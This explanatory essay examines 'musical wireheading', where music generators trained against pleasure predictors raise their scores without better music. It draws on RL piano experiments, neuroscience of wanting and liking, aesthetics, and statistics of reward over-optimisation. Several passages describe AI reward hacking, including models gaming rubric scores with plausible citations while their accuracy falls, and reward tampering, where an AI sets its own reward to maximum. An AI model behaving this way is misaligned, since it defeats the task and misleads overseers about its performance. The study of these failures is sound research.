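# Musical wireheading: what happens when a music-making system optimises pleasure directly

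## What musical wireheading is

Musical wireheading happens when a music-making system raises the signal that stands for the listener's pleasure while the music gets no better, or stops being music at all. Anyone who builds such a system needs a signal of this kind, which might be a rating, a play count or a brain reading. The term comes from experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains, and AI safety researchers borrowed it for machines that increase their own reward without doing the work the reward was for. Hardly anyone has applied it to music, though engineers already train music generators on predicted enjoyment.

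### A piano generator and its score

In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) started with a model that had learned to write piano music from about 217,000 MIDI files. A MIDI file records which keys to press, when and how hard, but contains no sound. A sampled piano turned each new piece into ten seconds of audio. A second model, Meta Audiobox Aesthetics, then predicted how much people would enjoy the clip on a ten-point scale, and the researchers trained the first model to raise that prediction.

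This is reinforcement learning, in which a system produces something, receives a numerical score called the reward, and is adjusted to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the system being trained the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing the next move, which here is the next note. The scores come from a reward model, a network trained on human ratings to predict how much people will like a clip and then used in place of human raters. Each prompt fixed little more than a tempo and a time signature, and the piano generator wrote eight continuations of it. Training made the continuations that scored above the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely.

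With nothing but a score to follow, a policy can drift a long way from anything it used to play. Jonason and colleagues therefore kept a frozen copy of the original generator and added a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In simplified form, training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ original)

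where β sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy gives each clip x a probability proportional to

original probability of x × exp(reward of x / β)

A clip that the original generator would never produce therefore keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. Among clips it could produce, small differences in score can greatly change their relative probabilities. When β is 1, scoring one point higher than another clip multiplies a clip's relative probability by 2.7. When β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the generator produces almost nothing but its top-scoring clips. The piano experiment used a β of 0.04, but on rescaled rewards, so these factors do not apply to it directly. The penalty is one example of a music prior, meaning anything that keeps a search close to existing music, and it does not measure whether anybody enjoys the result.

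### The chain from sound to reward

Several steps separate a clip from the number that trains the generator, and the human ones took place earlier, in people who were rating other clips:

sound → hearing → expectation → pleasure → rating → reward model → reward

Tone colour alone affects predicted enjoyment a good deal. When Jonason and colleagues rendered a batch of ten pieces with five different sets of piano samples, the average score ranged from about 5.3 to 6.6. That difference of more than a point came from the piano sound, not the composition. The predictor need not be wrong, since listeners may well agree that some of those pianos sound nicer.

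Expectation is the link to pleasure most specific to music. A listener who knows a style anticipates the next chord or the return of the beat, usually without noticing. Many music psychologists trace much of the pleasure of listening to how a piece confirms, delays or violates those expectations.

Pleasure here means the hedonic signal, which is the listener's enjoyment or a state that closely tracks it. In *Pleasure systems in the brain*, Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) review imaging studies in which food, sex, drugs and music produce strikingly similar activity across an overlapping set of brain regions. They warn that these images show correlation, and that a region may become active as a result of pleasure without causing it. If the overlap is real, music has no pleasure system of its own, and something other than music might activate the same system.

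Next the listener has to turn a feeling into a number. Any measurement that stands in for the hedonic signal is a hedonic proxy, and a rating is a fairly imprecise one. Berridge and Kringelbach point out that two people can give the same stimulus different scores because one has experienced a wider range of pleasures and pains. Paying attention to a pleasure in order to report it can also weaken it, according to work reviewed in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018).

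The reward model is also an imprecise measure of enjoyment. It predicts an average rating, which hides differences in taste. Meta's description of the "content enjoyment" scale combines emotional impact, artistic skill, artistic expression and subjective experience, and Meta has not disclosed the raters' cultural background or musical training. Still, the scores are far from arbitrary. In the comparison Jonason and colleagues give, a Chopin waltz scores 7.60, a John Cage sonata for prepared piano (a piano with objects wedged between its strings) 5.96, silence 3.24 and white noise 2.37. The predictor's mistakes matter because it is good enough to be worth training on.

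### Where the chain can break

Suppose the predictor slightly overrates clips with a soft rolling figure in the bass. The generator happens to produce the figure and scores well, so training makes it more common, until most clips contain little else. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score through flaws in what the score measures, while the scoring process runs as built. The ten-second window makes this plausible, since a pattern that would bore listeners after three minutes doesn't lower the score of a ten-second clip. Jonason and colleagues did see variety collapse when they pushed their training harder.

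Reward tampering means changing the process that computes the score or corrupting the information that reaches it. A streaming service that earns money for every play it reports would be doing the latter if it logged plays that never happened. Its score would rise, and the quality of its catalogue would become irrelevant because the log would no longer depend on anyone's listening. Discussions of AI usually concern tampering by the trained system itself. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory material on AI safety, describes an AI that gains access to its reward function and sets the reward to its maximum. The piano generator cannot do this because it can only output notes.

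A third failure, bypassing the music, happens inside the listener. A headset could stimulate the brain's reward system while a song plays. The listener would feel more pleasure, and their high rating would accurately report it. The chain would work from pleasure onwards, but the device would skip the part that runs from sound through hearing to expectation, so the added pleasure would not depend on hearing musical structure. A rough check is to scramble the notes and see whether the pleasure remains. If it does, the music was not producing it.

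Writers on AI disagree about how much of this counts as wireheading. AISafety.info uses the term only for cases where something stimulates an agent's reward mechanism directly instead of achieving the agent's goals. That covers the faked log and the headset but fits the repetitive piano badly, since nobody interfered with its scoring. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Wireheading* records a wider use, for any method that produces "counterfeit utility" by maximising a good feeling while failing to deliver what people value. Musical wireheading needs the wider sense, because a generator that exploits its predictor also raises the signal without achieving what the signal was meant to track. AISafety.info also distinguishes an AI that wireheads itself from one that wireheads people because someone told it to make them happy, and a music system could do either.

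### From rat electrodes to AI

In the early 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner were working in Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University. Others had found a site in the brain where stimulation made an animal avoid whatever had provoked the shock, and Olds wanted to know whether animals might also seek stimulation. According to his 1956 account in Scientific American, which HedWeb's page *James Olds* reproduces, one electrode missed its target and landed in a different nerve pathway. Whenever that rat went to corner A of a large box, the experimenter gave its brain a mild shock, and the rat kept going back. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Olds (2024), each burst of current lasted a quarter of a second and was triggered with a hand-held button.

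Olds at first attributed the behaviour to curiosity. Then he found that he could steer the rat to almost any spot in the box by rewarding each step with a shock. He starved it for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms and stimulation halfway down the right one. It stopped at the halfway point every time and never reached the food. An animal given a lever that controlled the current stimulated itself about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the power, it pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep. Olds and Milner announced the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). Some of their rats pressed more than 1,000 times an hour, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*.

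The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's novella "Death by Ecstasy", first published in 1969 under another title, a man seems to have starved to death with a current running into the pleasure centre of his brain. Many people credit Niven with coining the word, but readers disagreed in a forum thread, *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, and one traced it to William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* of 1959. The idea's link to laboratory research is clearer. Spider Robinson thanks Niven, and also Olds and Milner, "who started the whole thing", in the acknowledgments to Baen's edition of *Mindkiller*, his 1982 novel about the same idea.

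The story had become more definite by the time it reached writers on AI. In AISafety.info's version, rats could activate their pleasure centres by pressing a button, and some pressed it until they died of hunger or thirst. Nothing in Olds's description of his first animals is as extreme as these deaths. The claim about pleasure is the more serious problem, because the whole analogy depends on it.

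### Wanting and liking

A rat that presses a lever 1,000 times an hour plainly wants something, but it may not enjoy what it gets. For decades, most scientists did not distinguish wanting from liking. Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, says he believed until the late 1980s that they were two aspects of the same thing. Experiments on food reward changed his mind.

His group measured liking by facial reactions. A sweet taste makes a newborn baby relax its mouth and lick its lips, a bitter one makes it gape, and rats have recognisable versions of both reactions. The group measured wanting by how much an animal ate or how hard it worked. Stimulating rats through electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a typical self-stimulation site, made them eat at least four times their normal amount. If the current had made food more delicious, the rats should also have licked their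 lips more. They did not, and Berridge and Kringelbach report that if anything they showed more signs of disgust at sugar. Conversely, rats that had lost about 99 per cent of the dopamine neurons in the relevant pathways still reacted to sweetness as normal rats do.

Berridge and Kringelbach concede that an electrode could create a pleasure of its own without making food taste any better, so they went back to the human cases. The most notorious is a psychiatric patient known as B-19. Robert Heath put electrodes into his brain around 1970, partly in an unethical attempt to change his sexual orientation. B-19 pressed the button that stimulated his brain over 1,000 times a session, according to the BBC's *The science of addiction*. Heath wrote of "feelings of pleasure", but Berridge and Kringelbach found no quotation in which the patient himself called the stimulation pleasant. More recent patients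 with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a hub of the reward system, mostly could not tell whether the current was on. One of them spontaneously decided during stimulation to visit Cologne Cathedral, and went the day after the operation.

On this reading, most "pleasure electrodes" produced wanting with little or no liking. In his last publication, Olds treated whether anything like pleasure lay behind the effect as an open question. But Berridge and Kringelbach leave open that some electrodes cause pleasure, and they describe "hedonic hotspots" in rats, each about a cubic millimetre, where an opioid drug can at least double the signs of liking for sugar. Direct stimulation of real pleasure therefore looks possible, though the target is much smaller than the lever-pressing suggested.

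None of these experiments tested music, so what follows is an inference. A play count or a replay records what listeners go back to, which is closer to wanting. A rating given after a clip is closer to liking, though the match is loose, as already described. A service that tunes its music to replays could therefore end up with songs that people return to compulsively but do not much enjoy, while its metrics look excellent. This would be the kind of wireheading closest to what happened in the rats, although listeners would get little of the pleasure that the word usually implies.

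### Whether the result is still music

To say that a system no longer makes music, we need a way to tell whether its output is music. One test is to play the sound to people and ask whether they would call it music. This test is easy to run and follows the concept people use, but the answer will vary with the listeners' culture and what they have heard before.

The other test is a philosophical definition, and Jerrold Levinson's is among the best known. He defines music, roughly, as sound that a person organises in time to enrich or intensify experience through active engagement, such as listening, dancing or performing, in which people attend to the sounds largely as sounds. This definition requires a purpose and a particular kind of attention, but not melody or harmony.

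The two tests give different results for supermarket background music. Any shopper would call it music, but its makers may want shoppers only to linger and buy, without engaging with it at all. On a strict reading, Levinson's definition then excludes it. A concert piece built from microphone feedback gets the opposite results, because the composer organised it for close listening but many people in the hall will say it isn't music.

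The supermarket case is the most relevant one for an optimised sound. If a sound soothed or thrilled people who weren't attending to it, the public could still call it music even though it didn't meet the definition. Levinson's mention of a person is also a problem, because a generator chose the notes. The people who built and tuned the generator arguably organised the sounds indirectly, but if they asked only for a high score, it is not obvious that they organised anything for listening.

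### Three views

Almost nobody has discussed these questions under the name "musical wireheading". The nearest published use of the phrase is a short two-paragraph note on Samim's website, *Soft Wireheading Music* (2023). It proposes a feedback loop between models that predict a listener's emotional responses and models that generate music, so that users can "deliberately and precisely alter their mental states". Samim mentions brain–computer interfaces as one source of the predictions and expects uses in entertainment, healthcare, education and defence. The note contains no experiment. It presents the loop as a new medium that people would choose for themselves and does not suggest that anything has failed. It also says that meditation can produce bliss without any outside stimulus, which, if true, means that people need neither the music nor the system that generates it to reach that state.

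The serious arguments have to come from machine learning, music psychology and the philosophy of music, whose authors mostly had other problems in mind. They support three views of what would happen if a system maximised a listener's pleasure. The first is that the system would stop producing music, because the most pleasurable sound or stimulus need not be musical. The second is that the most pleasurable sound would still be music, because the pleasure depends on the listener following musical structure. The third is that if listeners truly enjoy the result, the system has not failed and nothing of value has been lost, even if the result is no longer music.

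## The view that maximal pleasure would leave music behind

A system that maximised a listener's pleasure might stop making music for two reasons. Other things might give the listener more pleasure than music does, as writers on music have discussed since the 1850s. Or the system might exploit errors in its measure of pleasure and produce neither pleasure nor music. The second argument comes from statistics and from research on language models, and nobody developed it with music in mind.

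### Hanslick's ether

The music critic Eduard Hanslick became the University of Vienna's first professor of music history and aesthetics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eduard Hanslick (1825–1904)*, his book *On the Musically Beautiful* (1854) went through ten editions in his lifetime. Hanslick thought the beauty of music lies in the tones themselves and in how a composer shapes them. He considered the feelings a piece stirs in listeners an effect of the music, not part of its beauty.

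Hanslick published an early version of part of the argument, *Ueber den subjektiven Eindruck der Musik und seine Stellung in der Aesthetik*, in a Viennese journal in August 1853. He describes enthusiasts who lie half awake in their armchairs and let the sound rock them. A good cigar or a warm bath does the same for these people as a symphony, he writes, though they don't realise it. He points them to a recent discovery, ether, which he says sends a pleasant, dreamlike intoxication through the whole body and far outdoes music for anyone who wants only the feeling. Later printings of the book add chloroform.

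Hanslick's joke comes with a test. A listener of this kind who hears several pieces of the same general character, such as boisterous and cheerful ones, stays in one mood throughout and misses what makes each piece different. If any of the pieces would have served equally well, Hanslick says, the listener is responding to the effect of sound and not to the art of music. He applies this even to the waltzes of Johann Strauss, which he admires, because they stop being music for people who only want something to dance to in time. By the same test, someone who puts on a "calm" playlist every night and never notices what is on it isn't listening to music.

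In the book Hanslick also imagines that someone has worked out exactly which feeling each musical element produces. A composer could then play on the listener's mind as if it were a keyboard. Hanslick thinks this would obviously not accomplish the task of art. The feedback loop that Samim proposed would work on the listener in more or less this way.

Much of the article expresses contempt for uneducated listeners, which the argument doesn't need. The useful part is the claim about substitution, which applies equally to a professor who listens for the pleasant feeling.

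### The argument in steps

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the same issue in his lectures on aesthetics, which survive as notes. He gave them in Cambridge in the summer of 1938, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Aesthetics*. He asked whether, if we listen to a minuet for its effect on us, something else with the same effect would do just as well. He plainly thought not. Elsewhere he wrote that a work of art aims to convey only itself.

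The philosopher Malcolm Budd called this mistake the "heresy of the separable experience" in *Music and the Emotions*, a critical survey of the main theories of how music relates to feeling. The mistake is to locate the value of music in an experience that a person could, in principle, have without the music.

1. People value music for an effect it has on them, such as pleasure.
2. Someone could describe that effect completely without mentioning the music.
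3. Anything else with the same effect is therefore worth as much to them as the music.
4. Something other than music produces the effect more strongly.
5. A system that looks for the strongest effect will therefore drop the music.

The three philosophers need only the first three steps. They find step 3 absurd and conclude that something is wrong with step 1 or step 2. Anyone worried about musical wireheading treats the argument as a forecast, which requires step 4 to be true as well.

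Step 4 is a factual claim, and none of the three offers much evidence for it. It is plausible enough for drugs or for a precisely placed electrode in the brain. But for a system that can only produce sound, step 4 requires some non-musical sound to please people more than any music does, which is much less obvious. Music makes up a tiny fraction of all possible sounds, but this doesn't support step 4, because most of the rest is close to white noise, which Meta's predictor scores below silence.

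### Pleasure taken in the music

The usual reply rejects step 2. When people enjoy a minuet, they enjoy particular things about it, such as the return of the opening phrase after a contrasting middle section. A description that omits the minuet therefore omits what they enjoyed. It leaves perhaps only a warm feeling of a certain strength, and if that feeling were all they wanted, they could get it from Hanslick's cigar instead of music.

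In *Explaining Musical Experience*, Boghossian says that a brute physiological account of how music produces emotion would not satisfy us. On such an account, air vibrations move the eardrum, nerve impulses travel to the brain, and the neurons that register the sound trigger others that produce an emotion. This is unsatisfying because a slammed door frightens us through much the same process, and we don't think there is anything in a slammed door to understand.

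Hanslick, who recommended ether to lazy listeners, gives a version of the reply himself. He says the most important part of musical enjoyment is the satisfaction of following and anticipating the composer's intentions, finding some guesses right and others pleasantly wrong. Ether gives the listener nothing to guess, and Hanslick thought proper listening had no substitute. His account is close to what music psychologists now say about expectation.

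The reply seems right about a lot of listening but doesn't cover all of it. Hanslick himself says that very many people listen passively. A commuter who wants to calm down might be as happy with a pill as with a slow movement, and for that commuter step 2 is true.

The reply also shows only that a substitute would give a different pleasure, not that it would give a smaller one. If a device pleased people more than any minuet could, they might prefer it even though they would miss the particular enjoyment of minuets. If anything, the difference strengthens the view that maximal pleasure would leave music behind, because a system that found the greater pleasure would have replaced musical enjoyment with something else.

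The more serious difficulty is that a reward is a number, so engineers have to record the music's effect on the listener without recording the music itself. Training treats two brain readings of equal strength alike, even if one listener was following a fugue and the other had just taken a drug. In this sense an engineer who rewards pleasure commits Budd's heresy by design, even if no listener ever does. The engineer could add a second reward for musical structure, but the system would then no longer be maximising pleasure alone.

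A reward model such as the one behind the piano generator is a slightly different case because it computes its score from the audio, so ether cannot raise the score. The model can still misjudge the audio, and the effects of such errors are a statistical question.

### Picking the best of 1,000 clips

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 clips and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-n sampling, and it is the simplest way to optimise for a score because it involves no training. Write the score as

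U = V + X

where V is how much listeners would really enjoy the clip and X is the reward model's error. Let V and X be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors are then as large as the real differences between clips, which makes this a poor reward model.

The variances add up, so U has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning clip's score therefore averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.58. To find out how much of this is real, we need the expected true value of a clip with a given score u:

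E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = u / 2

Half of the winning score is real and half is luck. The expected gain in true value is about 2.29 standard deviations.

A perfect judge would have gained 3.24, so even this poor reward model achieves about 70 per cent of the possible improvement, but it overstates that improvement by a factor of two. On a ten-point scale where clips average 6 and true enjoyment has a standard deviation of half a point, the model would score the winning clip at about 8.3, while listeners would on average rate it about 7.1.

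The best of a million clips gains about 3.4 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000. If the error's standard deviation were three times as large, the best of 1,000 would still gain about 1.0. In this model, optimising harder never pushes a system away from music that people like. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of true value, extreme errors are rare enough, and true value has no upper limit, then selecting for ever higher scores raises true value without limit.

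### Heavy-tailed error

That guarantee depends on how rare the extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are an example, since a single day's crash can outweigh months of ordinary movement.

In the model above, a clip could score 10 with a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If both follow normal distributions, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely, because two large values together are far more likely than one enormous value. If the error instead has a heavy tail whose density falls off as 1/x⁴, the second combination is about 17,000 times as likely as the first, so a very high score almost always comes from a huge error on an ordinary clip.

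In the limit the gain disappears completely. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavy tail, and true value has a much lighter one, then

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

Clips with extremely high scores are, on average, only as good as clips picked at random. For example, one clip in a hundred might contain a sound that the reward model overrates, sometimes by 10 points, sometimes by 100 and occasionally by 1,000. The highest-scoring clip is then the one with the largest overrating, and its musical quality doesn't affect the choice.

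A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose a trained generator matches the original model 99.9 per cent of the time, but one clip in every 1,000 scores 5,000 points above average. Its average score goes up by 5. If the original produced that kind of clip once in a million, the KL divergence is only about 0.006, so the penalty is very small. If the tail of the score distribution is heavy enough, there is always a more extreme clip that offers an even better trade-off between score and divergence. The exact formula for the best policy then breaks down, because its exponential weights add up to infinity. Kwa and colleagues note that this shows such policies exist, but training may not find them.

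They also checked whether two real reward models for language have heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and, for the larger one, another 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, and one set was ambiguous. An automated search for sequences that would fool the larger model found little worth exploiting. Using the best sequence it found 1 per cent of the time would have added 13 units of KL divergence and raised the reward by about 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and none of the sequences was music.

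Scores on a rating scale with a top mark can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded rewards as one way to avoid the catastrophe. But a ceiling doesn't make the reward model better at telling excellent clips from overrated ones. If every overrated clip scores a 10, and overrated clips outnumber excellent ones, a clip drawn from the top of the list will usually be overrated.

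### The over-optimisation curve

In both models so far, selection either helps or does nothing. With real reward models, it can also do harm. The standard demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), in which researchers at OpenAI trained language models against reward models of various sizes. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose output they used as the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons, then optimised the language models against these.

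The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. This is over-optimisation, meaning training past the point where a higher proxy score still indicates a better result. The researchers measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

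reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early improvement and β the drag that eventually overtakes it. The best place to stop is the peak, where the slope is zero. With best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Picking the best of 1,000 samples corresponds to a d of about 2.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

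They point out that independent normal error can't explain the fall, because with such error the gold score should always rise with the proxy. They mostly attribute the fall to outputs unlike the reward model's training data. A reward model might learn to score longer answers higher, which is right up to a point, and keep rewarding length well beyond it. Kwa and colleagues also think that error and true value are linked, so that whatever earns an undeserved high score tends to make the output worse. The music equivalent would be a predictor that learned from good recordings to score reverberation highly, and then rewarded a generator for adding far too much of it.

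Prediction errors can stop the music from improving without making it worse. Kwa and colleagues sketch a case that adapts easily to music. Suppose a predictor judges very good and very bad clips accurately but is noisy about middling ones, with errors that average out to zero. The very highest scores then go almost entirely to middling clips that the predictor happens to overrate. However many clips the system searches, it ends up choosing middling ones instead of the best it could have found.

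The KL penalty was disappointing in this experiment too, since runs with it reached no higher gold score than runs without it at the same distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues compare its effect to stopping training early, but warn that this result could depend heavily on their settings. A larger limitation is that the gold judge was also a model trained on human preferences. The experiment therefore measured drift away from a better proxy, and people might have noticed the decline earlier or later than the gold judge did.

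### What has changed since 2022

The same rise and fall has appeared repeatedly as training methods have changed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Many developers now score answers against a written checklist instead, but the problem remains. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained this way on medical questions improved on an independent measure until about step 240, when it reached 31.2 per cent. That measure then declined while the training score climbed to 72 per cent, and the model was worse at step 600 than at step 240.

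*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) reports a case where the independent measure was whether the answer was right. A model learned to search a lot and produce well-formatted answers with plausible citations, because each of these earned points separately. Its reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The objection that the judge was only another model doesn't apply here, because the answers were compared with the truth.

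The curve no longer looks inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which true quality may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover when a system selects among finished outputs. The paper adds that if a reward model overrates every output by the same amount, its scores are wrong but its ranking is still correct, so selecting on them does no damage. The damage depends on whether optimisation favours outputs that the model overrates more than others.

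The role of data is also clearer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a system should optimise when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. They treat possible outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that the improvement in true reward can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

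where K is the KL divergence from the original model and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of 1,000 clips has a K of 5.9, which gives a ceiling of 3.4 standard deviations when data is plentiful. The perfect judge's 3.24 sits just under it.

According to the formula, moving further from the original model stops helping once K passes roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Beyond that point, the system can learn nothing more from the reward model and risks exploiting its mistakes. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model as the judge, and their results closely matched the predicted growth in achievable gain. In the formula's simplest form, where the gain is proportional to √log M, this 500-fold increase in data raises it by only about 40 per cent. If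 music behaves the same way, a company can't expect to escape over-optimisation just by collecting more ratings.

Another remedy is to keep correcting the reward model during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. It proposes adapting the reward model as the policy changes, so that the policy can't exploit a fixed quirk indefinitely. Gao and colleagues had estimated that splitting training into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, would add an amount proportional to log k to the final score, so each extra round would add less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but with diminishing gains.

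### From worse music to no music

The two arguments describe different failures. Hanslick's listener under ether enjoys the experience and has lost only the music. In the statistical argument, V stands for the listener's real enjoyment, which stops rising or falls while the score goes up. A system that over-optimises a reward model finds the sound that the model is most wrong about, or something close to it, rather than the most pleasurable sound.

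A fall in enjoyment also doesn't mean that the output has stopped being music. In the heavy-tailed case, selection doesn't increase enjoyment, but if the clips come from a generator of piano music, the winner is still an average piece of piano music with an absurdly high score. Even a generator that has passed its peak and fallen below its starting level of enjoyment may only be producing dull pieces. For the output to stop being music, the generator has to be able to make non-musical sounds, and the reward model has to score them far enough above music to overcome any music prior that constrains the search.

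We can't tell from either argument how strongly real systems optimise. The philosophical argument assumes a search with no limits. The statistical one gives the shape of the curve, but α and β have to be measured for each reward model, and all the measurements described here come from language. The piano generator lost variety when its makers trained it harder, which at least suggests that music systems can reach the range where these effects matter.

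The two arguments also don't specify what sound would replace music. Hanslick names a drug, which has no sound, and V and X are only quantities. A system restricted to audio might settle on a soothing drone, on a small ornament that a predictor overrates, or on one piece repeated forever, as Eliezer Yudkowsky feared of a mind that never gets bored. Both arguments are compatible with any of these outcomes, and also with a very good song.

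## The view that the most pleasurable sound would still be music

Hanslick thought that much of the pleasure of music comes from guessing what comes next, and many music psychologists now agree. If they are right, a sound can't please anyone very much unless it contains patterns a listener can learn. A steady tone soon becomes completely predictable, and white noise has no pattern on which to base a guess. On this view, a system that searched all possible sounds for the most pleasurable one would end up producing music.

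### How an expectation becomes a reward

When a rising major scale stops on the seventh note, almost anyone who grew up with Western music will hear that note as unfinished and expect the eighth. The American music theorist Leonard Meyer built a theory on moments like this in *Emotion and Meaning in Music* (1956), arguing that feeling arises when something blocks a tendency to respond. Here the tendency is to expect the eighth note, and a composer who delays it makes listeners feel a pull they would otherwise not have noticed.

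Meyer's theory explains why a delay is stirring better than it explains why the delay is pleasant. David Huron offered a biological answer in *Sweet Anticipation* (2006). Animals that predict well tend to survive, so brains reward correct predictions. When the eighth note arrives, the listener enjoys having been right and attributes the pleasure to the note. When a prediction is wrong, Huron argues, a fast, reflex-like reaction treats any surprise as a possible threat, and then a slower appraisal finds nothing wrong. The relief can make a surprising chord feel better than an expected one.

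Robert Zatorre's group at the Montreal Neurological Institute has looked for this process in the brain. Many dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, which neuroscientists call a reward prediction error. *Pleasurable music affects reinforcement learning according to the listener* (Gold, Frank and colleagues, 2013) suggests that activity in the nucleus accumbens during pleasurable music consists of such errors, and that a pleasant musical surprise is a large positive error. On this account, the listener predicts the next note, compares the prediction with what arrives, and feels the difference as reward.

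The last step is the hardest to establish, because a reward prediction error requires an outcome that is better or worse than expected, and an unexpected note differs from what was expected without necessarily being better or worse. The group's main test is an experiment announced in McGill University's *Scientists prove difference between expected/actual outcomes cause reward response* (2019). Participants chose between arbitrary options, such as blue and yellow, that carried different chances of the music ending pleasantly or unpleasantly. Activity in the nucleus accumbens followed the calculated reward prediction errors. But the experimenters created the unpleasant endings by distorting the music, so the result doesn't show that an unexpected chord counts as better than expected. De Fleurian, Harrison and colleagues (2019) responded in the journal that published the experiment with *Reward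 prediction tells us less than expected about musical pleasure*.

Zatorre's group accepts this gap and proposes that the reward comes from learning. People will give up money for answers to trivia questions, even when the answers are of no use to them. A musical surprise might please listeners in the same way when it improves their understanding of the piece, and displease them when it undermines that understanding. This version best supports the view that the most pleasurable sound would be music, because a sound with nothing to learn would lack the source of the pleasure.

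### Surprise and uncertainty in numbers

To test any of this, researchers need to measure expectation. They define the surprise of a chord, in bits, from the probability p that a listener gave it beforehand:

surprise = −log₂ p

A chord with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and a chord with a probability of one in sixteen carries 4. Uncertainty describes the listener's position before the chord sounds. It is the entropy of all the possible continuations, which means their average surprise weighted by how likely each one is:

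uncertainty = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose a song is in C major and only four chords can come next. In the first context, a long G7 chord has led the listener to expect a C major chord. In the second, a new section has just begun and the listener has little idea which chord will follow. The probabilities are invented.

| Next chord | Probability after the long G7 | Surprise (bits) | Probability in the new section | Surprise (bits) |
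|---|---|---|---|---|
| C major | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.32 |
| A minor | 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.20 | 2.32 |
| F major | 0.04 | 4.64 | 0.20 | 2.32 |
| A-flat major | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.20 | 2.32 |
| Uncertainty | | 0.61 | | 1.92 |

Following the long G7 with A minor is a well-known trick called a deceptive cadence. It works because the listener was nearly sure a different chord would come next.

Because uncertainty is average surprise, listeners whose probabilities are accurate can't, on average, be more surprised than they were uncertain. A songwriter can't keep producing 4-bit surprises in a context with 0.61 bits of uncertainty. If A minor followed the G7 half the time, listeners would learn to give it a probability of a half, and its surprise would fall to 1 bit. To produce large surprises in predictable places, a system would have to establish a pattern, keep to it most of the time and break it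 rarely, much as a lot of songwriting does.

### Chords from the Billboard charts

Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure*, tested how surprise and uncertainty combine. They used a statistical model called IDyOM (Information Dynamics of Music) to calculate both for 80,000 chords from American hit songs. IDyOM estimates the probability of each chord from the chords before it. One part of the model learns from a large collection of songs, as a listener learns a style over years, and another learns only from the song so far.

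Thirty-nine people listened to 30 chord progressions from these songs and moved a slider to show how pleasant each chord was as it played. The researchers had removed the melodies and lyrics, transposed everything to C major and made each chord last 2.4 seconds. Nobody could name the songs afterwards.

Pleasure depended on the combination of uncertainty and surprise. Listeners rated chords highly when they were fairly sure what was coming and heard something else, like the A minor after the long G7. They also rated chords highly when they were unsure and heard something fairly likely, like the C major in the new section. The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *The Science of a Billboard Hit Song* (2019) suggests that in the second case listeners may have enjoyed guessing correctly. In the same article, Cheung says the results could help composers "or even computers"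 to write music. Predicted surprise and uncertainty would then serve as a proxy for pleasure.

The brain scans fitted the reward account less well. Activity in the amygdala, the hippocampus and the auditory cortex followed the combination of surprise and uncertainty, but activity in the nucleus accumbens followed uncertainty alone. Other studies connect the accumbens with musical surprise. *Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness* (Shany and colleagues, 2019) found that, among people who listened to three real pieces, those who enjoyed the music more had a stronger accumbens response to surprises. The surprises made the music more pleasant at some moments and less pleasant at others.

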